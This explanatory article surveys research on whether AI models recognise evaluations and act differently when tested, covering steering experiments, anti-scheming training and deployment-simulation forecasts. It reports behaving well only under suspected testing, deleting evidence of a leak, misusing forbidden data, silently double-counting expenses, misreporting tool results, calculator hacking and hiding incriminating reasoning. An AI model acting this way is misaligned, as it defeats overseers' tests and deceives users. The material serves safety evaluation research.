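Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in charge of simulated mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and company emails in the simulation revealed that toxic runoff sometimes reached three villages. The model wrote that this appeared to be a test scenario and refused to go on. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, describes this as the model's normal behaviour in that scenario. We can infer little from the refusal about what the model would do at a real mine, where it might not suspect a test.

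People use "evaluation awareness" for three different things: whether a model can tell a test from real use when someone asks, whether it raises the possibility unprompted, and whether the belief changes what it does. Only a change in behaviour directly invalidates a result. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *s* when it suspects a test and at rate *n* when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in a share *t* of test runs and a share *u* of real uses. If the situations are otherwise alike, the measured rate differs from the real one by

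(*t* − *u*)(*s* − *n*)

A model might suspect that it is being tested in 90% of test runs and 1% of real uses. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, while the rate in real use will be 4.95%. The two rates would be the same if the model were equally suspicious in both settings, or if suspicion didn't change its behaviour.

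### Asking the model

Evaluators measure recognition by showing a model records of tests and of real use and asking which is which. AISI did this with Claude Opus 5 before its release in July 2026, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card. AISI gave models pairs of real deployment data and synthetic reproductions and asked them to tell the two apart, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another test, AISI gave each model a record in which it had already begun to undermine AI safety research, and counted how often the model actively continued.

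| Model | Told real from synthetic data | Carried on undermining research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

A model's ability to recognise a test evidently doesn't determine how it behaves in it. Opus 5 was the best at spotting the synthetic data and also behaved best, as one would expect if it behaved well because it recognised the test. But Mythos 5 was second best at spotting the data and behaved worst by far.

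The recognition figures depend on how evaluators ask. Every model did better after AISI switched to prompts that brought out the ability better, so a low figure may only reflect a poor prompt. Comparing two records is also easier than judging one alone, and nobody asks a deployed model to make that comparison. Subject matter can also reveal a test. All the models could reliably tell AISI's sabotage tests from deployment data, probably in part because the tests involve higher stakes than ordinary work.

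A model that distinguished tests from real use with 95% accuracy in single situations, and misbehaved whenever it judged a situation to be real, would still misbehave in about 50 of 1,000 test runs. A model that misbehaved only when it was nearly certain the situation was real would be much harder to catch.

Researchers can sometimes check whether a model distinguishes tests from real usage by examining its internal representations, without asking it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that evaluations and real usage appeared largely separable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

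### Reading what the model writes

Most published awareness rates measure how often a model's reasoning or reply mentions that it might be in a test, usually as counted by another model. The rates vary widely between tests. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in over 80% of one set of honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. Opus 5 did so in 9.8% of AISI's standard sabotage runs and 2.8% of the runs that began with sabotage under way. AISI attributes these low rates mainly to its new methods for making test environments realistic.

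When asked, Opus 5 picked out the synthetic data 95% of the time. A model can have information and not write about it, so it may be aware of a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. Voiced suspicion was significantly higher in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, then lower in Opus 5 than in the models Anthropic compared it with, for reasons the company calls unclear.

A natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing each token) into short English descriptions, has provided some direct evidence of unspoken awareness. In one expense-auditing task, a receipt broke two overlapping rules, so adding both charges would count it twice. Opus 5 wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The tool's description at that point was "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without a note.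 Neither the task nor the model's visible text had mentioned a grader. Anthropic found this case in an early version of the model, among transcripts its monitors had already flagged, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The tool's descriptions can also be wrong, because a model generates them.

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to estimate how often the model recognises a test without saying so. It took responses to a contrived scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, sampled 50 tokens from each response, and used a similar tool to interpret the activations at each token. A response counted as aware if any of the 50 interpretations suggested awareness of a test. By this measure, the rate of unspoken awareness was very high. But this rule can overcount. If the tool wrongly reported awareness at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent,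 64% of the responses from an unaware model would count as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Anthropic used another approach with Claude Opus 4.5, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own. In some of the staged scenarios, the model wrote a user message saying that this was a test, and in rare cases it wrote instructions for grading the conversation.

A model's written reasoning may also become less informative as models gain control over what it contains. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model can control its reasoning more reliably than most earlier models, which the company takes as weak evidence that it will be harder to monitor. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate models' awareness of being tested because they miss reasoning that the model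 doesn't write out. It adds that most of the evaluating models come from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often said it was being tested. The scenarios were so alike that Anthropic expected the model to recognise them as tests even when it didn't say so.

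### Changing the belief

To find out whether a belief changes behaviour, researchers have to alter the belief and keep the test the same. With access to a model's internals, they can attempt this by steering. They record the activations for two prompts that differ in one respect, for example one that describes the assistant as undergoing testing and one that describes it as talking with a user. The difference between the two is a vector, *v*, that should represent "this is a test". While the model works through an actual test, they subtract some of that vector from its activations *h* at every token:

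*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

The number α sets the strength. If it is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model produces nonsense.

Anthropic tried 14 vectors on Sonnet 4.5. Four came from pairs of prompts, and ten were patterns in the activations that researchers had labelled with phrases such as "fake or suspicious content". The table shows the results in three sets of staged scenarios.

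| Scenarios | Voiced suspicion, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so chance has probably inflated it a little. On the honeypots, most vectors produced misaligned actions between 1% and 5% of the time, or never. Chance doesn't explain the whole effect, because ten random vectors produced no misaligned actions. This is also evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave.

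Awareness of being tested accounts for more of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good record on some tests than on others. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots, and weakening Sonnet 4.5's awareness through steering raised its rate most of the way to that level. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time and the steered Sonnet 4.5 only a few percent, so most of the improvement remained. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Sonnet 4 was tested without steering and might also have behaved worse with its awareness weakened.

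Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training. That version reacted more strongly, and its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots was sometimes higher than Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model also became better behaved in ways that don't depend on awareness.

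One honeypot gave the model a chance to delete files showing that it had leaked a company's techniques to students. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic weakened the "testing" vector, the model deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have damaged its reasoning. Subtracting the vector could also weaken the model's ethical behaviour directly, if "this is a test" and "act ethically" overlap in the activations. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the prompts used to create its vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule it out.

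In longer simulated conversations, weakening Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. For example, the steered model was told to train a content filter and warned not to use certain private data. It used the data anyway and wrote that doing so violated the policy.

### What later experiments found

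Anthropic ran similar experiments on later models, with different vectors and tests, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable.

| Model | What increased when awareness was weakened | What stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations, modestly; blackmail, slightly | Research sabotage, framing someone for a crime |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, flattery |
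| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts | Deception, power-seeking, self-preservation |

The row on Mythos Preview follows Hugo Bowne's summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, which adds that the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For Opus 4.5, steering with random vectors also raised misbehaviour in the simulated conversations, though by less, so part of the effect came from the disturbance of steering itself. Claude Opus 4.7 is an exception to the reassuring pattern, because weakening its awareness of being tested increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

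The null results for Opus 4.6 are good news, but steering reduced the model's awareness of being tested without eliminating it. When Anthropic checked the blackmail scenario with its 50-token method, unspoken awareness had fallen substantially but was still fairly high. The steered model's blackmail rate was near zero, but we still don't know what a fully unaware model would do.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one developer studying its own models, because steering requires access to model internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. AISI's work on Opus 5 is an outside check on test recognition and behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's belief that it is being tested, and some of its methods came from a collaboration with Anthropic.

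Researchers can test steering on a model whose real-use behaviour they already know. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write Python code in one style during tests and in another during real use. Steering then got the model to use its real-use style even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This shows that steering can reveal a hidden difference in behaviour, although one that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to uncover than one that arose by itself.

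In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding one's true objectives. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before it acted. Across 26 tests, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding important information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also more often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, making the model aware of a test reduced covert actions, and making it unaware increased them. They therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the drop to 0.4%.

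Steering the model and changing its written reasoning thus both produced effects in the same direction, although the methods have different weaknesses. Steering may damage the model's thinking, and changing the reasoning may give the model a line of thought it would never have produced. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research also tested Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low deception rates.

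The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for the model's better results. The model also improved on some tests that gave it too little context to know it was being tested, and where an identical situation could easily have come up in real use. The argument is sensible and would be stronger if developers reported results separately for the tests that models cannot recognise.

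### Tests of ability, and models that behave worse

So far there is little sign that awareness of being tested lowers scores on capability evaluations. To check whether Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were holding back, Anthropic weakened this awareness during a test of practical biology knowledge, and neither model's score changed significantly. For Opus 5, the company had a model screen 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. It flagged 18, and in 16 of those Opus 5 had found a way to game the test for extra points but decided not to use it. However, the biology questions were multiple choice, and a search through transcripts can miss a model that underperforms without writing about it.

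A model may also behave worse because it believes its situation isn't real. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1's activations found cases in which the model believed its environment was fake and knowingly failed a test of whether it would refuse. In the formula above, *s* is then larger than *n*, and the test overstates how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. But the model could also misbehave in ordinary use if it mistakes a real situation for a fake one. Anthropic now measures how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5. The company also watches for models that convince themselves that part of their environment is simulated when that would be convenient for the task.

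### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by removing cues that give it away, such as implausible names, evidence that turns up too conveniently, or a maintenance window during which nobody will check the logs. But details added for realism can also look staged. In the mining scenario, the instructions called for French wherever it would be realistic, and Sonnet 4.5 then listed the mixture of English and French among its reasons for suspecting a test. A model trained on a lot of text about AI testing can also recognise the details evaluators tend to include.

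AISI's methods for making tests more realistic brought voiced suspicion below 10%, but Opus 5 could still identify the synthetic data. Evaluators who checked only what the model says would think they had nearly solved the problem.

Tests built from real tasks avoid many of these cues, because real users wrote the requests. (The next section describes OpenAI's measurements of how often models take replayed conversations for tests.) These tests work best for common behaviour. Ordinary records contain few chances to sabotage safety research or cover up a crime, so evaluators still have to invent the situations they worry about most. Testing an agent safely also requires a simulated company or computer system, which may reveal the test even if the request is genuine.

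Developers can also stop teaching models what tests look like. Anthropic never trained Opus 4.5 on honeypots like the ones in its evaluations, and it removed other training material that it suspected of increasing awareness. An early version of the model voiced less suspicion of being tested than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training the rate had risen to a similar level. Anthropic's best guess is that it had taught the model to think carefully about why a user might send a given prompt, and a test is often a reasonable explanation. If so, developers would not want to remove this habit, because it also helps the model notice manipulation.

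### Should developers train models not to mention tests?

A developer could penalise a model during training whenever it writes that it may be in a test. The main objection is that the model may learn to stop writing about its suspicion while still suspecting tests. The penalty rewards this as much as it rewards a real loss of suspicion, and hiding the suspicion is probably easier to learn. Evaluators would then lose the warning sign that is easiest to check, and the test results would look more trustworthy without being so. Steering Opus 4.6 showed that a model can voice much less suspicion while keeping a good deal of unspoken awareness.

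Anthropic avoided this when it trained Opus 4.5 by only removing material, without adding training that directly discouraged awareness. A developer that did penalise such remarks could compare the model's activations before and after to see whether the awareness had disappeared along with the remarks. This check depends on how well the available tools can read activations, and it would lose its value if the developer then trained against those readings too.

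Others think developers needn't worry so much about whether a model recognises a test. If the model behaves well whether or not it suspects one, *s* equals *n* and recognition does no harm. Anthropic partly takes this view of Sonnet 4.5's refusals. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, it says that refusals caused by suspicion of a test are likely to be rare in deployment. It adds that when a real situation is outlandish, it is better for a model to voice doubts than to play along with something harmful.

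This is the right goal, but a test that the model recognises can't show that a developer has reached it. Evaluators would need to observe the model when it doesn't suspect a test, which is hard to arrange. Steering is the nearest substitute. Under steering, Opus 4.6 still refused to commit blackmail but became more willing to help with misuse.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. The first is that Opus 4.6 may cooperate with harmful requests from users more often than its tests suggested. The second is that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, so it would reason the same way, and refuse, with real users. In that case, *u* is nearly as high as *t* for such requests, and the test result is about right. Anthropic could find out which explanation is correct by checking how often this reasoning appears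 when real users send harmful requests, and whether the model refuses those requests as often as it does in tests.

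## Can misbehaviour after release be forecast before it?

A developer can avoid many of the cues that let a model recognise a test by replaying real users' past conversations. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, an unreleased model writes a new reply to each conversation. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies is the company's forecast of the rate after release, which it can later compare with the actual rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The method follows the "production evaluations" that three of the researchers published in December 2025, and reuses their categories of misalignment with slight refinements.

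### How the simulation works

Call the new model X and the already released model Y.

1. **Sample conversations.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. **Regenerate the reply.** X answers the message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
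4. **Fix the graders.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the team settles on a grading prompt for a language model and stops changing it.
5. **Estimate the rates.** The share of new replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
6. **Measure again.** After the release, the same graders score real replies by X.

The forecast, *r*(X → Y), is the rate of misbehaviour when model X answers messages taken from model Y's conversations. The rate after X's release is *r*(X). To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, for example, the researchers had it answer messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, which gives *r*(5.4 → 5.2). If a grader flags 30 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.

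They measure accuracy with a ratio, the multiplicative error:

max( *r*(X → Y)/*r*(X), *r*(X)/*r*(X → Y) )

A forecast of 15 per 100,000 has an error of 1.5× whether the observed rate turns out to be 10 or 22.5. Measuring error as a ratio suits rare faults, because 10 cases per 100,000 is only slightly more than 1 in percentage points but means ten times as many bad replies. The ratio can't be calculated if a grader finds no cases, so the researchers calculate each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of cases and *N* the number of replies.

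Each simulated conversation ends after one new reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted or how a fault might build up over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before they answer. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other 9 mostly concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. GPT-5 graded every reply, simulated and real.

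The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests, then compared the forecasts with two alternatives. The first used OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers nine of the harmful-content categories. The researchers converted scores on these prompts into predicted rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The second alternative was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

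The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, which were therefore blinded but not made before the release. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it was. One was an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other was a GPT-5.2 rate entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

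Williams and colleagues report all three stages. The table gives the p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the simulation had no real advantage.

| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, blinded | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation probably beats Challenging Prompts, but the evidence is weaker than the last figure suggests. The researchers say that figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

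### How good were the forecasts?

Across the three releases, there were 13 changes of at least 1.5× in the nine categories that both methods cover. The simulation correctly forecast the direction of 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where the methods disagreed. Three of those five concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change. This is a real weakness in a test, but without extremism the simulation's lead narrows to 9 against 7 out of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with 9 right against the simulation's 8. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, so most of these forecasts are retrospective.

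Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

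The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools. GPT-5.4 misreported or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This fault became three times as common, but the forecast was 21 times too low, so a developer relying on it would have expected the fault almost to disappear.

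Over all 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a crude forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across the releases, but for GPT-5.4, assuming unchanged rates also gives a median error of about 1.5×.

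The registered test leads to the same conclusion. It penalised each forecast according to how improbable the forecast had made the observed number of cases, then averaged the penalties over the 20 categories. The simulation did better than assuming unchanged rates in 11 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common faults, and leaving out only fabricated facts would have made it favour the simulation.

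Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes "no change" a hard forecast to beat. In the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation had a smaller error than that forecast in eight. This comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where assuming no change is wrong by at least 1.5×, and nobody knows before the release which categories those will be. But developers most need warning of large increases, which a forecast of no change can never give.

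### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because the new model's users write different messages from the old model's users. To separate the two, the researchers ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

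*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4)/*r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2)/*r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

In the first factor, the model and the users are the same, so any difference from 1 comes from the environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same, so any difference comes from the messages.

Suppose the observed rate is 20 per 100,000, the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the one with GPT-5.2's gives 8. The simulated environment has halved the rate and the older messages have lowered it by a further fifth, so the observed rate is 2.5 times the forecast. If the older messages had instead doubled the rate from 10 to 20, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have matched the observed rate.

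The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulated environment. If it had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the mismatch came from a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since addressed it. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software but can't control what its users write. New forecasts are needed to show how much the fix helps.

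The simulation can get the direction of a change right even when its rates are wrong, partly because some of the error affects old and new models alike. It estimated GPT-5.2's rate of hateful content at 14.3 per 100,000, when the observed rate was 17.8, and GPT-5.4's at 25.1, when the observed rate was 39.0. Both estimates were too low, but they correctly showed an increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

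Forecasts also depend on which conversations are sampled. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover seasonal differences, but now think the most recent conversations would probably have worked better.

### Do models recognise the replayed conversations?

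The researchers checked whether the simulation looks like a test by having GPT-5.2 answer messages from its own past conversations and comparing the results with its real conversations and with conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment or about how someone might grade or oversee it.

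| | Real conversations | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The conventional tests included staged scheming scenarios, AIME mathematics problems and SWE-bench. The detector identified them mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was usually trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

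GPT-5.2 was about as suspicious of being tested in the simulation as in real use, so this suspicion should hardly distort the forecast. However, in that comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might notice that those replies don't sound like its own.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

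Replaying an agent's work is harder because its behaviour depends on what its tools return. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs or contact other services, and those files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would solve this problem but could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

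OpenAI has a second language model play the part of the tools. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 records of employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 continued work that GPT-5.4 had originally done, and another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, they gave this simulator:

- the original record, so that it could repeat a result when the new model made the same call
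- a copy of the project's code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to some network services.

The researchers then showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But they had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and both were GPT-5.4, so a different judge might find signs that this one missed.

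Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work with simulated tools, the rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The paper also forecasts that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but doesn't compare this forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after release.

OpenAI now uses the method for its most capable models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still sometimes overreached, for example by using privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI cautions that its employees use Codex differently from outside customers.

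Some of the 53% drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. The graders judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra also did better on tests of its actions, such as whether it tries to get around a blocked command, so the improvement is probably real, but nobody can tell from the flags how large it is.

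### Can outsiders do the same?

Outside researchers can't access ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private ChatGPT data.

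Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with the private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as it had after its release. The WildChat conversations were much older than this fault, so old conversations can evidently bring out a new model's faults.

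WildChat conversations are short and rarely involve tools. About 67% of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. As one would expect, the forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely related to agents' work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times those in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6× they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

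Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but roughly tripled the error for one category, concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about behaviour in extreme situations or because common faults, such as made-up facts, determine much of the Petri score.

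The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They could check forecasts against real use only for OpenAI's own models, so it is unknown how well WildChat works for other companies' models.

### Faults too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a grader checks 100,000 simulated replies and finds no cases. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

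(1 − *p*)^100,000 ≈ e^(−100,000*p*)

The probability of a clean result falls to 5% when *p* is 3 in 100,000. The clean result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per 100,000. For other sample sizes, the upper limit after a clean result is about 3 divided by the number of replies tested. A service that sends a billion replies a day could still produce 30,000 bad ones daily, consistent with this result.

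The same formula gives the chance that a fault appears at least once in 100,000 replies:

| True rate | Chance of at least one case | Cases per billion replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 100 |

A developer would need to check about 3 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault at least once. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

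A single case of a new kind of fault isn't enough for an audit to find it among hundreds of thousands of ordinary replies. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new fault that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. A fault with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit found no new kind of fault, so the researchers concluded that GPT-5.4 had none above this rate.

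The calculation is sound, but its underlying assumption has had little testing. The audit's one success is calculator hacking, the only significant new form of misalignment the team knows of in ChatGPT during this period. The researchers showed afterwards that auditing a simulation would have revealed it before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this success is little evidence of how well the audit would find a subtler fault.

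### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that refuses a harmful request 1,000 times may still have a small chance of complying the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour.

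Most queries have a very low elicitation probability, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. *Q*(1,000) is then roughly what to expect from the most dangerous of 1,000 queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

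where *c* and *k* are constants. In other words, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log *Q* by the same factor. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of success and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. With natural logarithms, −log *Q* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in queries gives 5.18 for 10,000 queries and 3.89 for 100,000, or success rates of about 0.6% and 2%. The developer would learn that someone who sends 100,000 such queries will probably find one that works about once in every 50 attempts, although the most dangerous query in the test would work only about once in every 1,000.

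Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a whole set of queries will draw at least one harmful reply. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is dangerous, as with the attacker who tried 20 phrasings of one request.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which is much faster than generating thousands of replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

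Across all the sample sizes tested, this share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the queries.

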